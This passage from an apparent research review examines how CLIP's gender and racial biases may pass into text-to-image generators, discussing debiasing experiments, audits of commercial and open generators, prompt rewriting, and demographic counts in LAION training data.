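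Hamidieh and colleagues concluded that reducing one bias can increase another. But their comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because DebiasCLIP divides each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and the original model uses patches of 32 by 32. Some of the difference in racial bias could come from patch size. Testing DebiasCLIP against an unmodified model with the same patch size would show how much of the increase came from the correction for gender.

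## Whether bias in CLIP passes into the images

CLIP associates the word "nurse" with women, and generators that use CLIP mostly draw nurses as women, but CLIP's bias may not be the cause. CLIP and the generator both learn from captioned web images, so the generator could pick up the association from its own training images even if its CLIP component were unbiased.

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) used portraits of people in 146 occupations that Luccioni and colleagues had generated with Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, the researchers checked whether CLIP's text embedding of its name was closer to the embedding of the name with "man" added or with "woman" added. Occupations closer to "man" tended to have more men in the images, but the correlation was mild. A correlation across occupations can't show whether CLIP passed on its bias, because it would also appear if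 CLIP and the generator had learned the same stereotype separately. The researchers also used CLIP to label the images, which could produce some of the correlation by itself.

Researchers can learn more by studying a generator that processes text only through CLIP, or by changing the embeddings and keeping everything else the same.

### Generators steered by CLIP

VQGAN-CLIP and StyleCLIP allow the first kind of test because their image generators learned from pictures without captions. If two prompts produce different people, the difference has to come from CLIP, although the generator's training pictures still limit what it can draw.

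Wolfe and Caliskan tested how VQGAN-CLIP changes a face when given the prompt "an American person". They started from portraits of American volunteers in the Chicago Face Database instead of random values. They ran 200 steps with a version of VQGAN trained on paintings and tracked the brightness of a small patch of forehead. At its peak, brightness had risen by 35 percent in portraits of Black people, 20.4 percent for Latino people, 15.7 percent for white people and 13 percent for Asian people. American flags and bald eagles began to appear after about 80 steps. The patch later darkened again, often because a flag or long blond hair covered the forehead.

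White people's faces also became lighter, so part of the change may come from the procedure or from the paintings. Running the same portraits with the prompt "a person" would show how much of the lightening comes from the word "American". The amount of lightening also doesn't match the bias in CLIP's embeddings. CLIP associated Asian and Latino people with "an immigrant to America" much more strongly than it did white people (effect sizes of 1.19 and 1.41), and Black people only slightly more (0.22), yet Black people's faces lightened most. Darker faces have more room to lighten, so brightness is a poor measure of how much bias passes from CLIP into the images.

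In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) generated 100 images each for "an 18 year old girl" and "an 18 year old boy" with both VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The prompts differed only in gender. An automatic detector classified 42 percent of Stable Diffusion's images of women as sexualized, but no more than 9 percent of either generator's images of men. Two researchers also labeled the VQGAN-CLIP images by hand. They mostly agreed with the detector, though each flagged more images than it did. Many of VQGAN-CLIP's images of women showed only parts of the body, without the face.

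CLIP has a similar association when no generator is involved. Wolfe and colleagues collected 20 photographs of women and 20 of men in each of three fields, leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. They compared the photographs with job titles and with sexual descriptions. Relative to the photographs of men, those of women were significantly closer to the sexual descriptions in eight of nine CLIP models for business, seven for medicine and three for science.

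In VQGAN-CLIP, the prompt affects the image only through CLIP, so CLIP must be responsible for the difference between the images from the two prompts. Stable Diffusion's result is harder to attribute because its diffusion model also learned from captioned images.

StyleCLIP shows how the bias can enter an edit. Its generator, StyleGAN, has many channels, which are numbers that control properties of the picture. StyleCLIP changes one channel at a time in a set of images and records how CLIP's image embedding moves. Write Δi(c) for the movement caused by channel c, and Δi for the movement needed to match the prompt. The relevance of the channel is then:

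R(c) = mean of Δi(c) · Δi

StyleCLIP edits the channels with high relevance to the prompt, so if a beard moves the embedding toward "carpenter", a request for a carpenter will add a beard. In *Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP-based Image Editing*, Tanjim, Singh and colleagues give an example in which the prompt "Face of a carpenter" put a goatee on a woman. They also found that job prompts changed people's apparent gender, race and age in InstructPix2Pix, an editor based on Stable Diffusion that uses CLIP's text encoder.

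### When a biased embedding forces a biased output

Most later generators, including Stable Diffusion, learn the connection between words and pictures from their own captioned images. In principle, this lets them compensate for a biased embedding. Suppose CLIP's embedding of "nurse" is close to its embedding of "woman nurse". A generator trained on equal numbers of men and women captioned "nurse" could still learn to draw both for "nurse" and only women for "woman nurse", as long as the two embeddings differed.

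Kuchlous and colleagues proved that this has a limit. Let b be the neutral prompt "nurse", and let a₁ + b and a₂ + b be "woman nurse" and "man nurse". Let e(y) be the embedding of a prompt y, and p(y) the distribution of images the generator produces for y. TV is again the total variation distance, the share of images that would have to change for one distribution to match the other.

The theorem assumes that the generator responds smoothly to embeddings. At every noise level, its denoising function s changes by at most L times the change in the embedding:

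‖ s(x, e) − s(x, e′) ‖ ≤ L ‖ e − e′ ‖

It also assumes that the generator draws almost entirely different pictures for "woman nurse" and "man nurse", so that the distance between their distributions is at least 1 − ε for some small number ε. Let T be the length of the denoising process. The theorem is then:

If ‖ e(b) − e(a₁ + b) ‖ ≤ ε / (L√T),

then TV( p(b), p(a₁ + b) ) ≤ ε and TV( p(b), p(a₂ + b) ) ≥ 1 − 2ε.

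Take ε = 0.1. If "woman nurse" always produces women, then at least 90 percent of the people drawn for "nurse" are women.

The proof compares two runs of the generator, one for each prompt. Both start from the same kind of noise and differ only in the denoising function. A standard result based on Girsanov's theorem bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is another measure of how much two distributions differ. The bound is the squared difference between the denoising functions, added up over the whole process. Smoothness then limits that sum:

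KL ≤ ∫₀ᵀ E ‖ s(x, e(b)) − s(x, e(a₁ + b)) ‖² dt ≤ T L² ‖ e(b) − e(a₁ + b) ‖² ≤ ε²

By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), which is less than ε, and this proves the first part. For the second part, the distribution of images for "nurse" is within ε of the one for "woman nurse", which is at least 1 − ε from the one for "man nurse". By the triangle inequality, the distributions for "nurse" and "man nurse" are at least 1 − 2ε apart.

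Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness condition "an extremely strong requirement", and their own measurements suggest that CLIP doesn't meet it. In CLIP, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse". For embeddings of length one, these correspond to distances of 0.23 and 0.31, so the two gendered prompts are at most 0.55 apart. A generator that reliably draws different people for two prompts this close must respond sharply to small changes in the embedding, so L must be large. With ε = 0.1, the proof implies that "nurse" would have to be within about 0.04 of "female nurse" for the theorem to apply, which is less than a fifth of the actual distance.

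The paper presents an unbiased embedding as a necessary condition for a balanced generator, but the theorem covers only extreme bias. When the embedding of "nurse" is only somewhat closer to one gender than the other, the theorem doesn't determine what the generator will draw.

### Balanced images with biased embeddings

Kuchlous and colleagues also ran an experiment on milder bias. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on equal numbers of men and women but gave it biased embeddings for the prompts. The embeddings did not come from CLIP. They came from w2vNEWS, an older set of word embeddings whose gender bias other researchers had already studied in detail:

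| Word | Cosine similarity with "woman" | Cosine similarity with "man" |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 0.441 | 0.255 |
| "person" | 0.547 | 0.534 |
| "philosopher" | 0.176 | 0.290 |

The team used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 training images, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each of three classes. Everyone pictured was white and had black hair. Nurses wore blue scrubs in a hospital, philosophers wore tweed jackets in a library, and the generic people wore gray shirts against a plain background. The model trained on single words, so each image of a male nurse appeared with "man", "nurse" and "person". The word "nurse" therefore appeared with men and women equally often.

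The trained model produced images of just 64 × 64 pixels, some of which contained no recognizable person. Two reviewers discarded the unclear ones and agreed on a gender for the rest:

| Prompt | Images labeled | Women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 109 | 59.6% | 50.2 to 68.4% |
| "person" | 139 | 50.4% | 42.1 to 58.5% |
| "philosopher" | 130 | 44.6% | 36.3 to 53.2% |

The skew matches the direction of the embeddings. The result for philosophers alone could easily be due to chance, and the result for nurses is borderline. The 15-point difference between the two is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 2 percent of the time.

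The labels add some uncertainty. The reviewers discarded more than a third of the nurse images, and if male nurses were harder to recognize, the share of women in the remaining images would be too high. The nurses in the training images also looked younger than the philosophers, which could have made blurry faces look more feminine.

If the effect is real, the balanced images didn't fully cancel the bias in the embeddings. The model may not have been able to fully separate "nurse" from "woman", so some of what it learned about one word affected the other. A larger model or longer training might separate them better and reduce the skew.

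The experiment supports the claim that biased embeddings can skew a generator without any imbalance in its training images. But it tested only three words, one set of embeddings that wasn't CLIP's, and one small model, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is in Stable Diffusion or DALL·E 2. The skew was also mild compared with that in audits of DALL·E 2, where almost none of the CEOs pictured were women. To produce a skew that large, embeddings would need a much stronger effect in large generators, or the training images would have to contribute as well.

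### Correcting the embeddings of a trained generator

Researchers can also correct the embeddings of a generator that has already finished training. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, without changing the diffusion model. They started from pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If S is the set of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the two embeddings in a pair, and λ sets the strength of the correction, the embedding z of any prompt becomes:

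z′ = ( I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ )⁻¹ z

The matrix shrinks z along the directions in which the male and female versions differ and leaves the other directions unchanged. A separate matrix does the same for race. Chuang and colleagues calculated each matrix from 80 occupations and tested it on 20 others, using the same random noise with and without the correction.

They measured skew as the distance between the groups' shares in the images and equal shares. With two genders, a skew D means that the more common gender makes up 50 + 71D percent of the images on average. The table shows the results for the 20 test occupations:

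| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between male and female prompts | 0.54 | 0.16 | 70% |
| Gender skew in images, labeled by CLIP | 0.412 | 0.354 | 14% |
| Gender skew in images, labeled by people | 0.472 | 0.372 | 21% |
| Distance between prompts naming different races | 0.69 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Racial skew in images, labeled by CLIP | 0.528 | 0.455 | 14% |
| Racial skew in images, labeled by people | 0.723 | 0.589 | 19% |

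The correction removed most of the difference between gendered embeddings but left most of the gender skew in the images. According to human labels, the average share of the more common gender fell from 83 to 76 percent.

The experiment can't separate the skew due to CLIP from the skew due to the diffusion model. The obvious explanation for the skew that remained after the correction is that the diffusion model had learned from its own training images which people usually appear as doctors or firefighters. The corrected embedding still identifies the occupation, which may be enough for the model to default to the usual gender. But the correction may also have missed some of CLIP's bias, since it removes only differences that run along consistent directions, and the male and female prompts were still 0.16 apart.

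The reduction in skew doesn't prove that CLIP caused the skew that was removed, either. Adding "female" to a prompt, as OpenAI's correction to DALL·E 2 did, also changes who appears in the picture, and it would do so even if CLIP were unbiased. The experiment shows that embeddings influence the mix of people, but not that biased embeddings produced the original mix. A more direct test would train the same diffusion model twice on the same images, once with ordinary embeddings and once with corrected ones. Comparing generators that use other text encoders would be easier but less controlled.

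Tanjim and colleagues tried a similar correction for image editing. They identified the directions in CLIP's text embeddings that correspond to gender and race, and subtracted them from the embedding of the prompt. For each of 14 occupations, they edited 40 images with each editor. A classifier then measured how far each person's apparent gender and race had shifted from the original, and another measured how well the edited picture matched the occupation:

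| Editor | Gender shift, before → after | Race shift, before → after | Match to occupation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, faces | 0.301 → 0.236 | 0.109 → 0.112 | 0.203 → 0.181 |
| StyleCLIP, people at work | 0.266 → 0.169 | 0.165 → 0.150 | 0.223 → 0.213 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.351 → 0.290 | 0.194 → 0.174 | 0.346 → 0.151 |

The second row is the best evidence that the bias came from CLIP's text embeddings. The gender shift there fell by 36 percent, while the pictures matched the occupation almost as well as before. InstructPix2Pix's gender shift fell by 17 percent, but its match to the occupation fell by more than half, so the correction may just have weakened the whole edit. Race shifted about as much as before in both versions of StyleCLIP.

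CLIP could still cause part of the remaining shift in StyleCLIP, because the correction changes only the text, while StyleCLIP also uses CLIP's image encoder to decide which channels are relevant. The shift could also occur because a single StyleGAN channel controls several properties. For example, if most people with hard hats in StyleGAN's training pictures were men, the channel that adds a hard hat might also make the face look more masculine.

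### Choosing between embeddings in DALL·E 2

No one outside OpenAI could change the embeddings inside DALL·E 2, so the evidence about it comes from its published design. In that design, a biased match between words and pictures need not affect the decoder. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* reports a test on a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" written over it. CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 99.98 percent and "Granny Smith" almost zero, but the decoder, given the picture's embedding, usually drew apples and never iPods. The embedding evidently held information about the picture that CLIP's comparison with words did not reflect. In the same way, the decoder might draw a woman correctly from an embedding that CLIP scores as a poor match for "CEO".

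The choice of embedding is a more likely point of entry for the bias. CLIP's scores decide which of the prior's two draws reaches the decoder. Suppose a share p of the draws show men, and the man scores higher in a share w of the pairs that contain one man and one woman. The share of men after selection is:

p² + 2p(1 − p)w

Both draws show men with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). As an illustration, the table extends the earlier example, in which 70 percent of the draws show men and CLIP always scores them higher:

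| How often the man scores higher in a mixed pair | Men after selection |
|---|---|
| Never | 49% |
| 50% of the time | 70% |
| 62% of the time | 75% |
| 76% of the time | 81% |
| Always | 91% |

If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, the middle rows correspond to differences of 0, 0.44 and 1 standard deviations, the unit of the association score. So even a strong association in CLIP would add about 11 points here, not 21. If CLIP scored women higher, the same step would reduce the skew.

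Selection is unlikely to be the main source of DALL·E 2's skew. Luccioni and colleagues found that, for the most male-dominated fifth of occupations, only 1.4 percent of DALL·E 2's images fell in regions associated with women. Even if selection always favored men, the share would be that low only if the prior had already drawn about 88 percent men. The public version of DALL·E 2 also had a modified architecture, and OpenAI has not said whether it kept the selection step.

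### How CLIP scores reward stereotyped models

CLIP's bias can also influence which generators developers prefer. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a generator follows its prompts, is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its prompt. If images of one group score higher for a neutral prompt, a generator that draws that group more often can get a higher average score.

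Kuchlous and colleagues tested this with photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images. They scored the whole set against each word:

| Prompt | Average score, men | Average score, women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 | +0.020 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

Men scored higher for "doctor" and lower for "nurse" on the same photographs, so a general difference in picture quality between men and women can't explain the result. However, the male nurses might have looked more like doctors than the female nurses did, for instance because of their clothes, in which case part of the difference would be accurate. The test also covered only two occupations.

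By these averages, a generator that drew only men as doctors would score 1.3 percent higher than one that drew equal numbers of men and women. A generator that drew only women as nurses would score 3.8 percent higher. Kuchlous and colleagues put the advantage at over 5 percent, roughly the sum of the two. Even a small advantage could matter when developers choose between otherwise similar versions of a model.

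One alternative, averaging the image embeddings before comparing them with the prompt, left the bias about as large as before. Comparing each image with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score worked better, and the average score stayed roughly constant whatever the mix of men and women. However, this method requires developers to list the relevant groups for each prompt in advance, and it can still favor one group if CLIP matches "male doctor" to men better than it matches "female doctor" to women.

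## Whether generators without CLIP show the same skew

One clear case of a generator that skews without CLIP would prove that contrastive training is not necessary for the bias. It would not show how much CLIP adds to the skew in generators that use it, because two systems can produce equally skewed images for different reasons. Clear cases are also hard to find, because CLIP can influence a generator through the text encoder, the selection of training images or the captions, and companies publish little about their newest models.

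### Generators sorted by text encoder

The main alternative to CLIP is a text encoder taken from a language model. An early choice was T5, a Google model trained only on text to fill in missing passages. Newer generators use larger language models, and *Aligned but Stereotypical?* names the model that each of four generators uses.

| Text encoder | Generators |
|---|---|
| CLIP | DALL·E 2, Karlo, Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, SDXL |
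| CLIP and T5 | eDiff-I, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, FLUX.1 |
| T5 | The first Imagen, DALL·E 3 |
| A larger language model | SANA 1.5 (Gemma 2), Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 (Qwen2.5-VL), FLUX.2 (Mistral Small) |
| Unpublished | Imagen 4, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, GPT Image 1.5 |

Generators that combine CLIP with T5 can't show whether the skew occurs without CLIP. In FLUX.1-dev, CLIP supplies one vector for the whole prompt, while T5 supplies one for each token. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) steers the perceived gender and race of the people in the images by changing only the CLIP vector.

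DALL·E 3 encodes prompts with T5, but CLIP helped produce its training captions. Betker, Goh and colleagues report in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on a mix of captions that was 95 percent synthetic. A captioning model wrote the synthetic captions from CLIP embeddings of the images. If CLIP's embedding of a woman in a suit were close to its embeddings of pictures of secretaries, the captioning model might label her a secretary, and DALL·E 3 would learn from that caption.

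Google's first Imagen, from 2022, is a cleaner case because it used a frozen T5 text encoder instead of CLIP's. In a preliminary assessment, Google found that Imagen favored lighter skin and tended to follow Western gender stereotypes when drawing people at work, but it gave no counts. This suggests that a generator can be skewed without a CLIP text encoder. Imagen was not fully independent of CLIP, though, because Google trained it partly on LAION-400M, whose image-caption pairs were selected using CLIP.

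Among the open generators, SANA 1.5 may come closest to having no CLIP, because its encoder, Gemma 2, processes only text. The encoder Qwen2.5-VL also processes images, so contrastive training could have shaped its image component. In both cases, the name of the text encoder does not show how the developers selected their training images.

### Audits of current generators

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial products, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on January 28, 2026. He generated 400 images per product from each of four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", for a total of 3,200. DeepFace labeled the faces. The table shows the percentage of women:

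| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| "an individual" | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| "a person" | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| "someone" | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| All four | 93.7 | 29.4 |

The two products have opposite gender defaults, yet they rank the four prompts in the same order. Teo and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion also drew more women for "a person" than for "a human being" or "an individual". These words may appear with different people in web text and captions, and a generator could learn that pattern whatever encoder it uses.

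Race varied much less. DeepFace labeled 95.9 percent of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9 percent of those in GPT's as white. It labeled no one in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian. GPT's faces also had lighter skin tones, with nearly 90 percent in the two lightest of six categories. Balestri notes that the women often wore blush or other warm-toned makeup, which may explain part of the difference between the products.

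The audit by Mucher and colleagues includes two generators with known encoders. They generated 100 images for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, or 15,000 per generator. The table gives the average total variation distance from US census data (0 is a perfect match):

| Generator | Text encoder | Occupations | Places | Surnames | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | CLIP and T5 | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
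| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | CLIP and T5 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.523 | 0.452 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | Unpublished | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.299 | 0.312 |

Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both combine CLIP with T5, but their overall distances differ by 0.142. Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast have almost equal overall distances. Something other than the type of text encoder, such as the training data or later tuning, must cause much of the variation.

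Generators with similar distances can also make different errors. Imagen 4 Fast drew too many white people, and Gemini labeled only 172 of its 15,000 images as Black. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew too few white people and too many Asian people, including among CEOs. All three generators drew too few Black people.

These two audits can't show what happens without CLIP, because Google and OpenAI have not published the text encoders of the products tested. Open generators provide better evidence. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* compares four generators that use CLIP or T5 with four that use larger language models. Its score runs from 0, for equal shares of every group, to 1, when everyone belongs to the same group. These are the scores that two different models gave when they labeled the images:

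| Generator | Text encoder | Labeled by InternVL3 | Labeled by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.867 | 0.897 |

On average, the two generators without a CLIP text encoder were slightly more skewed than the four with one. The ranking depends on which model does the labeling. FLUX.1 Kontext scored higher than SANA with GPT-4o's labels but lower with InternVL3's. The researchers suspected that the instructions language-model generators add to every prompt contributed to the skew. But removing them lowered Qwen-Image's score only from 0.902 to 0.890 and SANA's from 0.876 to 0.867, so most of the skew has another source.

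*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested scenes instead of plain occupations. It took 4,705 stereotypes from collections written to test language models and turned each into a neutral prompt, such as "a mover helping with relocation". A model then rated how stereotypical each image was, from 0 to 5. On the final set of 1,831 prompts, Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image, GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 all averaged between 3.1 and 3.5.

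That similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because Dai and colleagues kept only prompts for which Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype. On those prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.15 and Qwen-Image 3.39. The full set of 4,705 prompts is the fairer comparison. On it, Stable Diffusion 3, which uses CLIP, was slightly more stereotypical, averaging 1.86 compared with 1.62 for Qwen-Image.

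The benchmark also tested whether prompts could override a generator's default. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, it followed 97 percent of requests that agreed with the stereotype and 54 percent of those that contradicted it. When asked for "a woman mover", it drew a man every time. Stable Diffusion 3 had the same kind of gap, but Qwen-Image's results show that a default can be this hard to override without a CLIP text encoder.

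Skew also varies among generators with related designs. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and women's average share was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share in US labor statistics. SDXL was more skewed than both the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which also uses only CLIP, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which adds T5. Versions of one model family differ so much that a few generators per type of encoder are not enough to estimate the encoder's effect.

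### When companies rewrite the prompt

As with DALL·E 2, an audit of a commercial product may not measure the image model alone, because the company may change the prompt before the model receives it. If only one of two companies does this, an auditor who doesn't know about it might attribute the difference between their products to the design of the models.

DALL·E 3 is the best-documented example. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 turned a user's vague request in ChatGPT into a detailed prompt for the image model. In an early trial, the people in users' images were mostly white, young and female. This partly reflects what the users asked for, but OpenAI also describes the pattern as the model's default. OpenAI responded by instructing GPT-4 to add more varied descriptions of people when users hadn't specified them, whereas DALL·E 2's July 2022 correction added only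 a few words to prompts.

OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts met its aims, on a scale that is meaningful only for comparing versions. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second language model revise each prompt raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without this step to limit delay and complexity. Some rewrites went too far, such as one that took a prompt about tiny potato kings and added a Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens.

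Rewriting can also increase skew. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, a language model expanded neutral occupation prompts into long descriptions, often adding words such as "his" or "late 40s". Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's skew score rose from 0.773 with the short prompts to 0.861 with the expanded ones. The test used each expanded prompt for ten images, so a single "his" could produce ten men, which explains part of the increase. A product that rewrites the prompt for each request would give more varied results.

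In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of color. Google paused Gemini's generation of people on February 22. The next day, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He did not say whether the tuning changed the prompts or the model. An audit that month might have found little skew toward white people, but that would have been evidence about the tuning, not the text encoder.

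The simplest way for auditors to detect prompt rewriting is to read the final prompt, which OpenAI's API returned with each DALL·E 3 image. If the company hides the final prompt, an auditor can ask for a person holding a sign and look for added words on the sign, as Andy Baio did with DALL·E 2. If a system adds such words to 5 percent of prompts and always shows them in the image, an auditor who generates 60 images has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. But a sign without extra words doesn't prove that the system leaves other prompts alone. OpenAI found that a prompt about two people with "we the people" signs could bypass the diversity instructions in ChatGPT.

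If a prompt for a historical group whose members were all white produces people of several races, the system is probably adding diversity somewhere, though not necessarily in the prompt. If the model is open, an auditor can also run the downloaded weights and compare the results with those from the company's service.

As with DALL·E 2, the results limit how much the products could have rewritten prompts. In Balestri's audit, DeepFace labeled only about 4 percent of the people in Gemini's images and 3 percent of those in GPT's as anything other than white, so the products probably didn't add other races to prompts much more often than that. They could still have added gender, so their opposite gender defaults may come from rewriting rather than from the image models.

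The companies' own comparisons have the same problem. OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, reports in its summary of OpenAI's GPT-4o addendum that GPT-4o's images of people were more diverse than DALL·E 3's. But the two products differ in their image models, training and possibly prompt handling, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one of these.

### Changing only the text encoder

The most informative experiment would train the same image model on the same captioned images with different text encoders, then compare the demographics of the people each version draws for neutral prompts. *A Survey of Diffusion Based Image Generation Models* (2023) describes a similar experiment from 2022, in which Google compared text encoders of several types and sizes for Imagen and found that the largest T5 performed better than CLIP encoders of similar size. Google measured image quality and how well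 the images matched the prompts, but not the demographics of the people in them.

In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a version modified to reduce bias, so the original and modified encoders both came from contrastive training. Betker and colleagues trained otherwise identical T5-based generators on different captions, but measured how well the images matched the text, not the demographic mix of the people shown.

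Replacing CLIP with T5 would not isolate the effect of contrastive training, even if nothing else in the generator changed. The two encoders also differ in size and training text, and T5 can learn that nurses are usually women from ordinary prose. A better control would be a text encoder trained on CLIP's own image-caption pairs with another objective, such as predicting the caption word by word.

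The image model can also contribute to the skew. *LightFair* (2025) measured bias in Stable Diffusion's text embeddings and in its finished images, and concluded that the text encoder introduces bias and the image model amplifies it. The paper used CLIP for both measurements, so CLIP's own biases may affect the result. If that conclusion is right, replacing the text encoder would remove only part of the skew.

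Results from the first Imagen, SANA and Qwen-Image make it very unlikely that a generator needs a CLIP text encoder to be skewed. They are weaker evidence that skew can arise without any contrastive training, because CLIP or a similar model may have influenced these generators' training data.

Researchers can learn even less from the comparisons about how much CLIP added to the skew in DALL·E 2. Suppose that a generator with CLIP and one with T5 both draw men in 90 percent of their images of CEOs. The first might have learned from data in which 75 percent of the CEOs were men, with CLIP adding 15 points, while the second learned from data in which 90 percent were men, with T5 adding nothing. A researcher who compared only the outputs would wrongly conclude that CLIP had no effect. To measure its effect, the researcher would also need to know who appeared in each generator's training data.

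## How far the make-up of the training data predicts the bias

To measure how much a model adds to a skew, researchers need to know who appeared in its training images. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the people in DALL·E 2's training data. LAION-400M is a useful substitute because its developers built it as an open counterpart to the private datasets used to train CLIP and OpenAI's first DALL-E (*LAION-400M*, 2021). But its captions often omit a person's gender and race, and the dataset is too large to label by hand.

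In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues automatically labeled the people in the whole dataset and tested whether the resulting counts could predict gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

### Counting people in 400 million images

LAION's web addresses stop working over time, but Girrbach and colleagues used a copy of the images from September 2022 that still covered 90.7 percent of the original pairs. The object detector YOLO11 drew a box around each person it found, 276.8 million in total. One person checked 200 images and found that 82.5 percent had no errors, 10 percent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 percent were missing at least one box.

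If the detector missed women more often than men, every later count would be wrong. The team therefore tested it on two sets of photographs labelled by people. It detected men at a slightly higher rate in one set and women at a slightly higher rate in the other, so it probably has no consistent gender bias.

The team then removed boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. More than a quarter of the detected people, those who appear smallest, therefore have no gender or race label.

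The researchers labelled gender by using three vision-language models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) to sort three million boxes into "male", "female", "mixed" and "unclear". All three models agreed on about 73 percent of the boxes. The researchers then took 25,000 examples of each category, nearly all of them unanimous, and used most of them to train a classifier based on SigLIP. The classifier gave the agreed label for 97.2 percent of the images held back for testing, but these were mostly easy cases, since the models had to agree on an image before it could enter the test. On two datasets with human labels, the classifier matched those labels for 95 and 90 percent of people.

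To train the race classifier, the team searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and sampled a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box as an example only if all three models assigned it to the group that the caption suggested. The models did so for 33.5 percent of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7 percent of those for "Latino". The classifier was therefore trained on a small and probably stereotypical selection of Latino people, and it may miss many others.

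The race classifier was right for about 87 percent of its test images, and it agreed with human raters almost as often as they agreed with each other. It labeled white people "unclear" more often than people in other groups, so its counts probably understate the share of white people.

### Who appears in the data

About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent showed women, while the rest were mixed or unclear. About 28 percent showed white people, four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. Race was unclear in more than half of the boxes, so white people made up at least 56 percent of those with a race label.

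Two smaller audits counted people in other ways. Garcia and colleagues created PHASE, a set of labels for Google's Conceptual Captions, by having three crowd workers label each of 35,347 people. The workers saw only the part of the image that contained the person, so the setting couldn't influence their answers about gender or race.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million web addresses from the English and multilingual parts of that dataset. They could retrieve only 46 percent of the images, in which they found 79,902 faces large enough to label. They labeled every face with both FairFace and DeepFace. The table leaves out people without a clear label as far as the published figures allow:

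| Audit | Dataset | Men, among men and women | White, among people with a race label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | LAION-400M | 55% | At least 56% |
| Garcia and colleagues | Conceptual Captions | 64% | At least 62.5% |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, FairFace | LAION-5B | 57 to 61% | 50 to 60% |
| Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, DeepFace | LAION-5B | Over 70% | 50 to 60% |

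All the counts have more men than women and a white majority or close to it. The size of the gender gap varies between counts, and much of that variation comes from the labeling. Chance variation in the LAION-5B sample was only about half a percentage point, but when FairFace and DeepFace labeled the same faces, their results for the share of men differed by at least 9 points, a gap that labeling more faces would not have resolved.

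Men also outnumber women in curated data. Garcia and colleagues compared their counts from web data with MSCOCO, an older collection for which people wrote the captions. The ratio of men to women was 1.8 to 1 in the web data and 2.0 to 1 in MSCOCO. Garcia and colleagues concluded that the web data was more imbalanced because they compared the gaps in percentage points, which were 28.5 in the web data and 23.7 in MSCOCO. The gap was smaller in MSCOCO because a smaller share of the people in it had a clear gender label.

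Combinations of attributes can be much rarer than you would expect from the count for each attribute. In PHASE, 13,651 of the people were white men and only 823 were Black women. In LAION-5B, women were overrepresented among younger people and men among older people, with the change at age 30 according to FairFace and 40 according to DeepFace. A generator that links "CEO" with older people could draw more men partly because the older people in its data are mostly men.

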